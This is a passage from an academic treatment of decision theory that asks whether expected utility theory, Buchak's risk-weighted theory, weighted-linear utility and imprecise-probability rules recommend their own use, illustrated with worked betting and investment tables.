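This expression is greatest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2/2$. Using $q$ instead of $p$ therefore costs you

$$\frac{p^2}{2} - \left(pq - \frac{q^2}{2}\right) = \frac{(p-q)^2}{2}.$$

If your credence in rain is 0.6, the results are as follows.

| Your proxy's credence in rain | Expected utility by your credences | Cost to you |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
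| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A proxy with a credence of 0.4 refuses the bet at prices between 0.4 and 0.6, where you would buy it. A proxy with a credence of 0.8 buys it at prices between 0.6 and 0.8, which you think are too high. Small errors in the proxy's credence matter much less than large ones, because doubling the gap between its credence and yours doubles both the range of prices at which it chooses wrongly and the average loss on each wrong choice.

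Pettigrew uses a bet of this kind in his Locke Lecture to show how selective the theory can be. If Verity maximises expected utility and has a credence of 1/3 that Paolini will win, she will delegate her choice only to others who maximise expected utility with the same credence. Strictly, she should also accept anyone who buys at the same prices for other reasons, since the test evaluates a strategy by the acts it picks. In a 2023 draft, Pettigrew considers a wider range of decisions, with two acts, two states and four utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For nine values of $p$, he plots the expected utility of choosing with credence $q$, and every curve peaks at $q = p$.

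The theory is less selective about proxies when you know more about the choices ahead. If your credence is 0.6 and you are certain that the price will be above 0.8, a proxy with a credence of 0.3 will refuse, just as you would.

In the betting example, the price can take infinitely many values, so the proof uses an integral instead of a sum. The claim that departing from the theory's recommendations always lowers expected utility then requires an assumption Savage did not make. Because his probabilities need only be finitely additive, one act can be better than another in every state and still have the same expected utility. Similarly, a strategy could pick an inferior act in every one of infinitely many problems without lowering its expected utility. Pettigrew and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that credences about decision problems are countably additive.

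### The same quantity in weather forecasting

The cost $(p-q)^2/2$ is closely related to the quadratic score, or Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of $q$ receives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it stays dry. A forecaster whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.28 if she reports 0.8. The difference is 0.04, twice the cost shown in the table for using 0.8.

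The two quantities match in each state, as well as on average. Averaged over all the prices, buying below $q$ yields

$$q - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \text{ if it rains, and } -\frac{q^2}{2} \text{ if it stays dry.}$$

In either state, the result is a fixed amount minus half the quadratic penalty. The quadratic score therefore measures how well a credence guides a person who does not know what price a bet will have. If some prices are more likely than others, the same calculation produces a different score, which penalises mistakes more heavily in the ranges where prices are more likely. As long as every range of prices has some chance, a person still expects to do best by using her own credence.

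*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) says that scores with this property make credences "immodest", the term Lewis used for methods of learning. It also argues, without mentioning bets, that scores should have the property. For any probability, a person could learn that it is the objective chance of rain, and it would then be her only reasonable credence in rain. If she expected another credence to be at least as accurate according to the score, the score would let her abandon the only reasonable one.

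### From the axioms to the result

The proof by Pettigrew and colleagues starts from the expected utility rule, not from P1 to P7. It also assumes finitely many states, which P6 excludes. But if there are only finitely many problems, we can reach the same conclusion from P1 and P2 without mentioning probabilities or utilities.

Let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be the events that the person faces problems $D_1, \dots, D_n$. A strategy $\sigma$ is then an act in Savage's sense, because on each event $E_i$ it gives whatever the act $\sigma(D_i)$ gives. Let $\sigma^*$ be a strategy that picks from each problem an act she finds at least as good as any other in it, given that she faces that problem.

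We can turn $\sigma$ into $\sigma^*$ by changing one pick at a time. Changing the pick for $D_1$ alters the results only on $E_1$. By P2, whether the change is an improvement depends only on how she ranks $\sigma^*(D_1)$ and $\sigma(D_1)$ given $E_1$, not on what the strategy gives on the other events. By assumption she finds $\sigma^*(D_1)$ at least as good given $E_1$, so the altered strategy is at least as good as $\sigma$. The same reasoning applies to the other problems, and after $n$ changes we have $\sigma^*$. By transitivity, $\sigma^* \succsim \sigma$. If she strictly prefers the new pick at any step, then $\sigma^* \succ \sigma$.

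The patient can reason this way about her instructions. Suppose she has written "Medicine 1, or else mild". Replacing Medicine 1 with Medicine 2 matters only if the medicines are in stock, and then she prefers Medicine 2. Replacing the mild treatment with the experimental one matters only if they are out of stock, and then she prefers the experimental treatment. These two improvements take her from the bottom row of the table to the top. Savage's businessman reasoned the same way about the election, whereas the patient is uncertain about which decision she will face.

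This derivation uses neither P3 nor P4, so it does not require a consequence to have the same value in every state. It applies even to the cautious Mr Smith, whose bets on his wife's operation do not reveal a consistent ranking of events. If his preferences satisfy P1 and P2, he will approve of instructions that match the choices he would make himself. The derivation assumes that when he faces a problem, he will act on his current preferences conditional on facing it. It also covers only a finite list of problems, because transitivity can link only finitely many steps.

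Someone who rejects P2 could object that expected utility theory passes the test only because it contains that axiom. This is largely correct, so the pass is not independent evidence for P2. But the derivation does show that a person who rejects P2 can no longer assume that improving her pick in one problem improves her plan as a whole, because the value of the new pick may depend on what she would have received if a different problem had arisen.

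### Good's theorem on free evidence

The mathematics of the proof was first used to answer an earlier question. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer challenged the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On this view, a horse has one probability of winning given only that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer the probability based on more evidence if both are correct. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a theorem showing that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision and often raises it.

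Suppose the patient can have a free test before choosing between the two medicines. The test is positive for 80 per cent of people with Illness 1 and 20 per cent of people with Illness 2. The table shows how much each result contributes to the expected utility of each medicine. For example, she has a 0.32 chance of having Illness 1 and testing positive, and a 0.12 chance of having Illness 2 and testing positive, so the first entry is 0.32 × 9 + 0.12 × 3 = 3.24.

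| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 3.24 | 2.16 | 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 |
| The better medicine after each result | 3.24 | 4.8 | 8.04 |

Without the test, she must choose a whole row, and the best total is 6. With the test, she can take the larger entry in each column, which gives 8.04. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces Good's proof to this comparison. If $g(j,k)$ is the contribution of result $k$ to the expected utility of act $j$, then

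$$\sum_k \max_j g(j,k) \ge \max_j \sum_k g(j,k).$$

The two sides are equal if the same act is best after every result. A weak test that could raise the patient's credence in Illness 1 from 0.40 to at most 0.43 would be worthless for this decision, because Medicine 2 remains better until that credence reaches 7/16 (0.4375).

The self-recommendation proof by Pettigrew and colleagues takes the largest entry in each column in the same way, with decision problems in place of test results. The person's credences stay the same while the available acts change, which is the reverse of what happens in Good's theorem.

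Savage gave an earlier version of Good's result in chapter 7 of *The Foundations of Statistics*, and Ramsey had sketched another in the 1920s, in a two-page note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. She showed that a person who makes a series of bets with more information has expected gains at least as great as a person who makes them with less. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, argues that defining the value of evidence was a more important step than proving the theorem. Hosiasson, Ramsey and Good all defined it as the value of the acts that the evidence leads a person to choose. The self-recommendation test values a picking strategy in the same way.

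### From judging credences to judging theories

Good assumed that a person responds to evidence by *conditionalization*, which means adopting her earlier credences conditional on that evidence. The patient's credence in Illness 1 would then be 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, after a positive result, and 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, after a negative one. Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, asked whether she should plan to respond this way. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* sets out his proof that no other rule for changing her credences can have a higher expected utility. By her present credences, the best act after a positive result is the one with the largest entry in that column of the table, and conditionalization always leads her to it.

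Another rule may do equally well in a particular decision. If the patient moved only to 0.5 after a positive result, she would still take Medicine 1 and lose nothing. But she would wrongly refuse a bet on Illness 1 at a price of 0.6, which she should accept with a credence of 0.73. A rule that moved her only to 0.42 would fail even in the choice of medicines, because she would take Medicine 2 whatever the result and the test would be wasted. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace later adapted Brown's proof to show that conditionalization also maximises the expected accuracy of a person's credences, on any score that makes credences immodest.

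Brown supposed that the person knows which decision she will face. Schervish and Levinstein instead compared the credences a person might bring to a range of possible decisions. The unknown price of the bet on rain is an example of their approach. It can also reveal a fault in credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. She will receive an offer of a bet on one or the other, with equal chances, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Whether or not it rains, her average result is

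$$\frac{1}{2}\left(0.6 - \frac{0.6^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(-\frac{0.6^2}{2}\right) = 0.12.$$

With coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the figure would be 0.125 in either state, so she would do better on average whatever the weather. Pettigrew has proved a similar result for many other ways of being uncertain about future decisions. Unlike a Dutch book argument, this one does not need a bookmaker who deliberately offers her a losing combination of bets.

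The table compares these arguments with the self-recommendation test.

| | What the argument holds fixed | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Credences, conditionalization, expected utility theory and one decision problem | Whether to look at free evidence |
| Brown | Prior credences, expected utility theory and one decision problem | Rules for updating credences |
| Schervish and Levinstein | Expected utility theory and a range of decision problems | Credences |
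| Pettigrew and colleagues | Credences about states and about decision problems | Decision theories, each by its own standard |

*Self-recommending decision theories* credits Schervish and Levinstein with the idea of judging part of a person's decision-making by how it performs across many possible decisions. When the part being judged is the rule for choosing, the calculation a person uses to compare strategies changes with the rule. For expected utility theory, that calculation is a sum that we can divide up by decision problem, and the whole proof depends on this.

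## Risk-sensitive theories that reject their own choices

In theories that permit Allais's choices, the value of a plan is not a sum of separate terms, one for each decision problem. A person who uses such a theory can pick the best act in every problem and still end up with a plan that the theory forbids.

### Weighting results by their rank

The economist John Quiggin published his theory of *rank-dependent utility* in 1982, for gambles with known probabilities. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, from 2013, applies the same formula to a person's own credences. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) describes the two theories as formally identical but different in purpose, since Quiggin meant to describe how people choose and Buchak means to say how they should.

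Expected utility theory combines two attitudes, credences and utilities. Buchak adds a third, which is how much a person cares about what happens in an act's worse states compared with its better ones. A *risk function* $r$ represents this attitude. It turns each probability into a number between 0 and 1, rises continuously, and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Suppose an act might yield the utilities $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

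$$REU = x_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

This is Verity's way of scoring bets, with a general function $r$ in place of the cube. It multiplies each improvement on the worst result by $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. If $r(x) = x$, the score is ordinary expected utility. If $r(x) = x^2$, an even chance of 100 or nothing scores only 25, so the person would rather have a sure 30. A function that raises probabilities, such as $\sqrt{x}$, represents a taste for risk.

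Because $r$ always rises, improving any possible result improves the score. Buchak thinks that reasoning about means and ends requires this, but not that each improvement count in proportion to its probability.

The theory permits Allais's choices. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives Buchak's own illustration, in which $r(x) = x^2$ and the utilities of nothing, 1 million dollars and 5 million dollars are 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1, the sure million, scores 1 and Gamble 2 scores 0.9901. Gamble 3 scores 0.0121 and Gamble 4 scores 0.02. The person therefore chooses Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.

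### Two problems and four sets of instructions

In *Self-recommending decision theories*, Pettigrew tests Buchak's theory on someone who will face one of two decision problems and thinks them equally likely. The outcome of each option depends on which of two equally probable states is actual, and the risk function is again $r(x) = x^2$.

| Problem and act | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted score |
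|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, act A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First problem, act B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Second problem, act C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second problem, act D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

The theory requires A in the first problem and C in the second. Suppose this person has to leave instructions before learning which problem will arise. Each of the four possible sets of instructions has four equally likely results.

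| Instructions | Possible results | Risk-weighted score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 3, 4, 6, 19 | 4.875 | 8 |
| A or D | 3, 6, 7, 9 | 5.0625 | 6.25 |
| B or C | 2, 4, 8, 19 | 4.8125 | 8.25 |
| B or D | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 5.125 | 6.5 |

The score in the top row, for example, is $3 + (3/4)^2 \times 1 + (1/2)^2 \times 2 + (1/4)^2 \times 13 = 4.875$. The theory requires the bottom row, which reverses both of its verdicts on the separate problems. Only the top row matches those verdicts, so the theory is strongly self-undermining for this person. Expected utility theory does not undermine itself here, because it favours B in the first problem and C in the second, and "B or C" has the highest expected utility in the table.

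The risk-weighted scores conflict because a result can get more weight relative to its probability in a single problem than in a plan. C is attractive because it offers a chance of getting 19. When C is on offer, that chance is 1/2 and the function gives it a weight of 1/4, half the probability. When the person is writing instructions, the chance is 1/4 and the weight is 1/16, a quarter of the probability.

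### Allais's table in a stockbroker's instructions

Pettigrew and colleagues show how to construct such cases from Allais's gambles. An investor can buy a safe stock that pays 1 million dollars, or a risky one that pays 5 million unless the company fails, in which case she gets nothing. Her credence that it will fail is 1/11. With the utilities and risk function from Buchak's illustration, the safe stock scores 1 and the risky one scores $2 \times (10/11)^2$, or about 1.65, so she would buy the risky stock.

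Suppose there is only an 11 per cent chance that her broker will be able to buy either stock. Otherwise she will receive 1 million dollars.

| Instructions | Stocks on offer, company fails (0.01) | Stocks on offer, company survives (0.10) | Stocks not on offer (0.89) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safe stock | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Buy the risky stock | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | 0.9901 |

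The rows of this table are Allais's Gambles 1 and 2, so the theory requires her to tell the broker to buy the safe stock, although it forbids her to buy that stock herself.

Another investor with Allais's preferences might favour the safe stock when choosing for himself. The recipe then needs a small change, so that he receives nothing if the stocks are not on offer. His two instructions become Gambles 3 and 4, and since he prefers Gamble 4, he has to tell the broker to buy the risky stock. The problem also arises for an investor who is indifferent between the stocks. Adding a small enough bonus, say a dollar, to both results of the risky stock makes her prefer it without reversing her preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2. This step would not work for someone who finds the stocks impossible to compare, but theories designed for caution about risk usually treat the lack of a preference as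 indifference.

The same construction works for any violation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Suppose a person prefers $f$ to $g$, but prefers a gamble that gives $g$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h$ otherwise to one that gives $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h$ otherwise. Now suppose that with probability $\alpha$ she will face a choice between $f$ and $g$, and that otherwise she will get $h$. She will pick $f$ if the choice arises, but her preferences beforehand require her to leave instructions to pick $g$. Economists usually think of such gambles as run by a randomising device such as a biased coin, but here the probability comes from her uncertainty about which problem she will face.

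### Weighted-linear utility

*Weighted-linear utility*, which the economist Soo Hong Chew developed in 1983, also permits Allais's choices. Each consequence $x$ has a utility $u(x)$ and a positive weight $w(x)$, and a gamble that yields consequences $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$ has the score

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)\,u(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)}.$$

A cautious person gives bad consequences more weight. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, object that Buchak's theory violates *betweenness*, the condition that a random mixture of two gambles should never be better than both or worse than both. For example, if the first investor tells the broker to buy the risky stock, she has an 11 per cent chance of getting that stock and otherwise gets a million. She prefers the risky stock to a sure million, yet she ranks this mixture below both.

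Anyone who satisfies betweenness and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer the safe stock to the risky one. Weighted-linear utility satisfies betweenness, so the first version of the recipe doesn't work against it, but the second version does. Let the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million be 0, 0.8 and 1, and let their weights be 3, 1 and 1. The safe stock scores 0.8 and the risky one scores 10/13, or about 0.77. If the investor gets nothing when the stocks are not on offer, telling the broker to buy the safe stock scores about 0.032, and telling him to buy the risky one scores about 0.036. In his Locke Lecture, Pettigrew lists both weighted-linear utility and Buchak's theory as sometimes strongly self-undermining.

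### The unknown price again

These examples use specially chosen numbers, but much more ordinary uncertainty can cause the same conflict. Suppose the earlier bet, which pays 1 if it rains, is offered at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose also that your credence in rain is 1/2 and $r(x) = x^2$. Buying at price $t$ yields $-t$ or $1 - t$, which scores $-t + (1/2)^2$, so you should buy at any price below 0.25.

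Now consider the policy of buying at every price below $c$. Its worst possible result is $-c$. Adding the weighted improvements, first from $-c$ up to 0, then from 0 up to $1 - c$, and finally from $1 - c$ up to 1, gives

$$-c + \int_0^c \left(1 - \frac{y}{2}\right)^2 dy + (1-c)\left(\frac{c}{2}\right)^2 + \int_0^c \left(\frac{z}{2}\right)^2 dz = -\frac{c^2}{4} - \frac{c^3}{12}.$$

| Buy at any price below | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
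|---|---|---|
| 0 (never buy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | −0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.094 | −0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.073 |

Every policy of this kind scores below zero, except the one that never buys. Buying at a different set of prices would not help, because you would pay more for the same chance of winning. The theory therefore requires you to buy the bet whenever the price is below 0.25, and also to leave instructions never to buy it.

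When you are offered the bet at a price of 0.2, your chance of winning is 1/2, and the function gives the prize a weight of half that probability. Under the policy, the chance that you will both buy the bet and win it is only 1/8, and the function gives this a weight of 1/64, an eighth of the probability. Losses get more weight than their probability, because they are the worst possible results and most of the policy's other results are zero.

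Less caution reduces the conflict but does not remove it. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, you would buy at prices below about 0.35, but the highest-scoring policy is to buy below about 0.28. Pettigrew reports that in this example, for any credence and any risk function except the neutral one, the theory recommends using a different credence or risk function.

### Are the examples contrived?

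A defender of Buchak's theory could say that nobody has exactly an 11 per cent credence in being offered two particular stocks, with a million dollars as the alternative. Even the example with the unknown price involves only one kind of bet. Real people are uncertain about a much wider range of decisions, and the theory might approve of its own use when they consider all of them.

Pettigrew made a first attempt to find out in a blog post. He considered all 279,841 decision problems with two acts and two equally probable states in which the four utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and he supposed that a person thinks each problem equally likely. Someone with a risk function of $x^2$ should then prefer to choose with $x^{1.5}$, someone with $x^{1.5}$ should prefer an exponent of 1.4, and so on down to 1.1. Risk-seekers with an exponent of 0.5 should prefer 0.6, and so on up to 0.9. Pettigrew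 conjectured that only the neutral function, which gives expected utility theory, recommends itself.

The advice here is to be less cautious, whereas in the example with the unknown price it was to be more cautious. This is probably because a pick's worst result is often far better than the worst result in the whole range of problems, so it gets much less extra weight in a plan than in the single choice. To correct the theory by adjusting the risk function, someone would therefore have to know which decisions lay ahead.

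Pettigrew and colleagues extended the search in 2025. They used nine credences from 0.1 to 0.9 and fifteen exponents from 0.5 to 2, excluding 1. For each combination, they drew the four utilities independently from one of 25 *beta distributions*. This family of probability distributions between 0 and 1 includes a flat one and others weighted towards middling, high or low values. In all 3,375 combinations, the theory forbids every strategy that picks for it. For each, they also found a better strategy that uses the same theory with a different exponent.

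They have no theorem that covers all ways of being uncertain, and none is possible, because a person who is certain which problem she will face will always approve of the theory's pick. They also searched only choices between two acts in two states, and a better strategy can be only slightly better. But no combination in the range they searched passed, which makes it hard to maintain that only an unlucky or artificial set of credences causes trouble.

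### Changing one's credences to fit the plan

Another defence is to accept the verdict on plans but say that the person's credences change when the time comes to carry one out. The test assumes that if the state is independent of which problem you face, learning which problem you face doesn't change your credences about the state. Conditionalization requires this, but several standard arguments for conditionalization, including Brown's, assume that rational people maximise expected utility. A defender of Buchak's theory need not accept those arguments, and could adopt whatever rule for changing credences makes the theory recommend the acts in the plan it ranks highest.

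Such a rule would require the investor to lower her credence that the company will survive, which starts at 10/11, or about 0.91. When she learns that the stocks are on offer, the theory will let her buy the safe one only if her credence $q$ satisfies $2q^2 \le 1$, so it has to fall to 0.71 or less, although the offer is no evidence about the company. In Pettigrew's pair of problems, her credence in State 2 would have to rise from 0.5 to at least 0.58 on learning that she faces the first problem, and fall to 0.48 or less on learning that she faces the second.

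Pettigrew and colleagues call this a possible way out but "a significant bullet to bite". The problem is clearer if we change what the investor receives when the stocks are not on offer. If she receives nothing, her best plan is to buy the risky stock, and she can keep her credence of 0.91. Her confidence in the company would therefore depend on a prize that she already knows she will not receive. Such a credence may help her choose correctly, but it no longer measures how likely she thinks the company is to survive.

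### Making a plan and keeping to it

Buchak's defence against charges of inconsistency over time relies on how a person carries out a plan. Buchak distinguishes three ways of choosing, and a variation on Allais's problem shows how they differ. Before the investor decides between Gambles 1 and 2, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 11, and to add a bonus worth 0.005 to whatever she wins. If the winning ticket is one of those, her choice will be the same as the one between the two stocks, and she will prefer the gamble on 5 million.

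- If she chooses *naively*, she accepts the offer because she intends to take Gamble 1 with the bonus, then changes her mind if the ticket is numbered 1 to 11.
- If she chooses in a *sophisticated* way, she foresees the change of mind. Accepting would amount to taking Gamble 2 with the bonus, which scores 0.9951. She therefore refuses the information and the bonus and takes Gamble 1, which scores 1.
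- If she chooses *resolutely*, she accepts the offer and takes Gamble 1 whatever she learns, for a score of 1.005.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs objected that the sophisticated chooser gives up something better she could have had, since at every step she was able to do what the resolute chooser does. Buchak replies that sophisticated choice makes sense only if we think of a person over time as a series of different decision-makers. None of them can choose the whole plan, so none is at fault. If we think instead that the same person makes all the choices, she should choose resolutely. Buchak does not decide between these views, but suggests that the second may be better for anyone who thinks a person's life has a unity that a group of people lacks.

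Sophisticated choice doesn't help with the stockbroker, because the investor makes only one choice, which is to have the broker do what her theory would forbid her to do. Resolute choice, which McClennen defended, does help, because it requires her to buy the safe stock even if she answers the telephone herself. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people who care about a gamble as a whole should let the risks they have already run affect their later choices. On this view, the million dollars that the investor might have received is still relevant after she learns she won't receive it.

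Under this policy, two investors with the same credences, utilities and risk function may have to choose differently between the same two stocks, because one had expected a million dollars if she did not reach this choice and the other had expected nothing. The right choice also depends on when each made her plan, and an investor who never made one has no plan to follow. The natural way to remove this arbitrariness is to have a single plan for a whole life, as in Savage's "Look before you leap". But then the theory evaluates only whole lives, and we can no longer find out what it recommends in Allais's problem by applying the formula to the four gambles.

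### Risk over a whole life

Buchak has an independent reason to apply the theory to whole lives. Simplifying a problem by combining outcomes can change the theory's scores, though it doesn't change expected utility. Thoma and Weisberg use a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. With $r(x) = x^2$, it scores 5/9. The lower two results form an even gamble between 0 and 1, which scores 1/4. If we replace them with a single result worth 1/4, the whole gamble scores only 4/9. Buchak therefore holds that the theory applies only to final outcomes, whose value to the person does not depend on anything further. A small world that treats "1 million dollars" as an outcome is too coarse.

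This gives a defender a reply to the stockbroker examples, whose tables treat sums of money as final. Thoma and Weisberg calculated what happens when Allais's prizes are not treated as final either. A millionaire's life can still go well or badly, so they replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on its old utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where a million dollars is worth 1. They considered this charitably small, since it makes a person more than 99.9999 per cent sure that life without the million will be worse than they would expect life with it to be.

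| | Score with definite prizes | Score with uncertain lives |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.02 | −0.073 |

The theory now requires Gambles 2 and 4, as expected utility theory does with the same utilities. The investor would want the risky stock whether she bought it herself or left instructions, so that example no longer produces a conflict. But the theory also no longer permits Allais's choices, which were a main reason for adopting it. Gamble 1 appealed to people because its outcome was certain, and a person's life as a whole remains uncertain even if she takes that gamble.

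Thoma and Weisberg looked for versions of the theory that would restore Allais's choices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but a person would then have to give odds of less than one in $10^{23}$ to a run of bad luck as bad as a million dollars is good. With 0.19, the exponent has to lie between 2.5 and 2.6, and with 0.2 they found none that works. People with such exponents would also be very cautious, since someone with an exponent of 2 already refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 299. Supposing that rich people's lives are more secure did not help much. With standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes and an exponent of 2, Gamble 2 still narrowly beats Gamble 1.

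A defender could follow McClennen, who thought an outcome is final wherever the person chooses to stop looking ahead. The investor could treat a million dollars as a definite prize after all. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the theory's advice would depend on how she happened to frame her decision. This approach would also bring back the original conflict over her instructions.

Even when outcomes describe whole lives, the theory is not guaranteed to recommend its own use. Unless the risk function is neutral, the theory still violates independence for other gambles, and for each violation there is some set of credences about future decisions under which the theory rules out its own choices. Such conflicts may well be less common, though, because Buchak grants that people who apply the theory to whole lives will, on some plausible assumptions, choose much as expected utility maximisers do.

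## Rules for imprecise probabilities and for no probabilities

Buchak's theory still uses exact credences but changes how they combine with utilities. Other rivals to expected utility theory use imprecise credences or none at all.

### Beliefs without exact numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a climate example to show how much an exact credence requires. The example is the claim that the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Even if a credence of 0.75 seems about right, it is hard to see what could favour it over 0.7497. Anyone with a credence of exactly 0.75 must also think the rise exactly as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin.

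Defenders of exact credences regard them as an ideal that people fall short of because they lack time and insight into their own minds. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes his argument that a person may see clearly that the evidence makes any exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary". He distinguished this person from someone who has an exact credence but cannot tell what it is.

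We can represent indefinite beliefs with a *credal set*, which is a set of probability functions. For the temperature, it might contain every function that gives the rise a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. People often picture the set as a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions. When the person learns something, each member conditionalizes on it. If members disagree about which of two acts is better, the person has no preference between the acts, and adding a small bonus to one of them need not create a preference. Credal sets therefore suit people who violate Savage's completeness axiom.

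### Three rules

Each function in a credal set gives every act an expected utility. Three well-known rules use these figures in different ways.

- *Γ-Maximin* looks at each act's lowest expected utility across the set, and requires an act for which this figure is highest.
- *E-Admissibility*, which Levi defended, permits an act if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected utility of all the available acts.
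- *Maximality* forbids an act only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility according to every function in the set.

E-Admissibility and Maximality agree whenever there are only two acts. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* gives an example with three acts where they disagree. A coin has an unknown bias, so the credal set contains every probability $p$ of heads from 0 to 1. We can treat pounds as units of utility.

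| Act | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | −5 | $15p - 5$ |
| Bet on tails | −5 | 10 | $10 - 15p$ |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bet on heads has positive expected utility if $p$ is above 1/3, and the bet on tails does if $p$ is below 2/3. Every function in the set therefore ranks at least one bet above not betting, so E-Admissibility forbids not betting. Maximality permits it, because the functions differ on which bet is better. Γ-Maximin requires it, because either bet could have expected utility as low as −5.

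Bradley counts this example against E-Admissibility. The rule permits a person to decline when only one of the bets, on heads or on tails, is available, but not when both are. A defender can reply that having both bets lets the person toss a fair coin to choose between them, which gives an expected gain of 2.50 whichever way the biased coin lands. If this mixture is an option, Maximality also forbids declining both bets, and the two rules always agree when every random mixture of the acts is available.

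Maximality can be very lenient. Suppose one bet on the same coin pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads and a penny otherwise. Maximality permits the second bet because it pays a penny more if the coin never lands heads. Γ-Maximin requires the second bet. Bradley concludes that none of the rules is entirely satisfactory, and that Maximality may rule out some unreasonable choices without showing that the rest are good.

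Troffaes (2007) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that E-Admissibility and Maximality permit fewer acts as a person's beliefs become more definite. When the set contains only one probability function, both rules become expected utility theory. Γ-Maximin usually picks out one act however little the person knows, so it is less able to pass the self-recommendation test by permitting many acts.

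### Γ-Maximin and Ellsberg's urn

For Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls, the natural credal set gives red a probability of 1/3 and black any probability from 0 to 2/3. Pettigrew and colleagues add £1 to every result of the two bets that people usually reject. People who dislike ambiguity strongly enough will still reject these bets, and Γ-Maximin requires them to.

| Problem and act | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected utility |
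|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem: bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First problem: bet on black, plus £1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Second problem: bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Second problem: bet on red or yellow, plus £1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |

The only picking strategy that picks for Γ-Maximin here consists of the two usual choices. Suppose a person has an even chance of facing each problem. If the ball is red, the usual choices yield 10 in the first problem and nothing in the second, an average of 5. They also average 5 if the ball is black or yellow. The opposite choices average 6 for every colour. So every function in the credal set gives the usual strategy an expected utility of 5 and the opposite strategy 6. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the only strategy that picks for it, which makes it strongly self-undermining for this person. The result would be the same if the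 bonus were a penny instead of £1.

The conflict arises because ambiguity can cancel out in a plan. A bet on black is ambiguous, and so is a bet on red or yellow, but exactly one of them wins whatever the colour. Someone who plans to take whichever of the two is available has an even chance of winning and faces no ambiguity. When she faces one problem by itself, the other bet no longer offsets the ambiguity.

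This result depends on her knowing the odds of facing each problem. If she had no idea of them, her credal set would include the possibility that she was certain to face the first problem. The lowest expected utility would then be 3.33 for the usual strategy and 1 for the opposite strategy, so Γ-Maximin would permit its own strategy. But she might later learn that the odds were even. It would be strange if this information, which gives her no evidence about the urn, required her to reverse both choices in her plan.

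### E-Admissibility and coordination

E-Admissibility is not strongly self-undermining in this way. A person can choose one probability function from her credal set and maximise expected utility with it in every problem. Each of her choices is then permissible, and so is her whole strategy, because it also has the highest expected utility under that function.

Suppose an agent's credal set covers both states and decision problems, and the two are independent under every function in the set. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that E-Admissibility then permits a strategy exactly when at least one of these functions gives probability 1 to the strategy picking an act that maximises expected utility by that function's probabilities for the states. A similar result holds without independence if the agent updates each function on the decision problem she faces.

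The earlier bet pays 1 if it rains, and its price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the credal set gives rain every probability from 0.4 to 0.8, E-Admissibility requires a person to buy at prices below 0.4 and refuse at prices above 0.8, and allows either in between. Here are three strategies that follow this rule.

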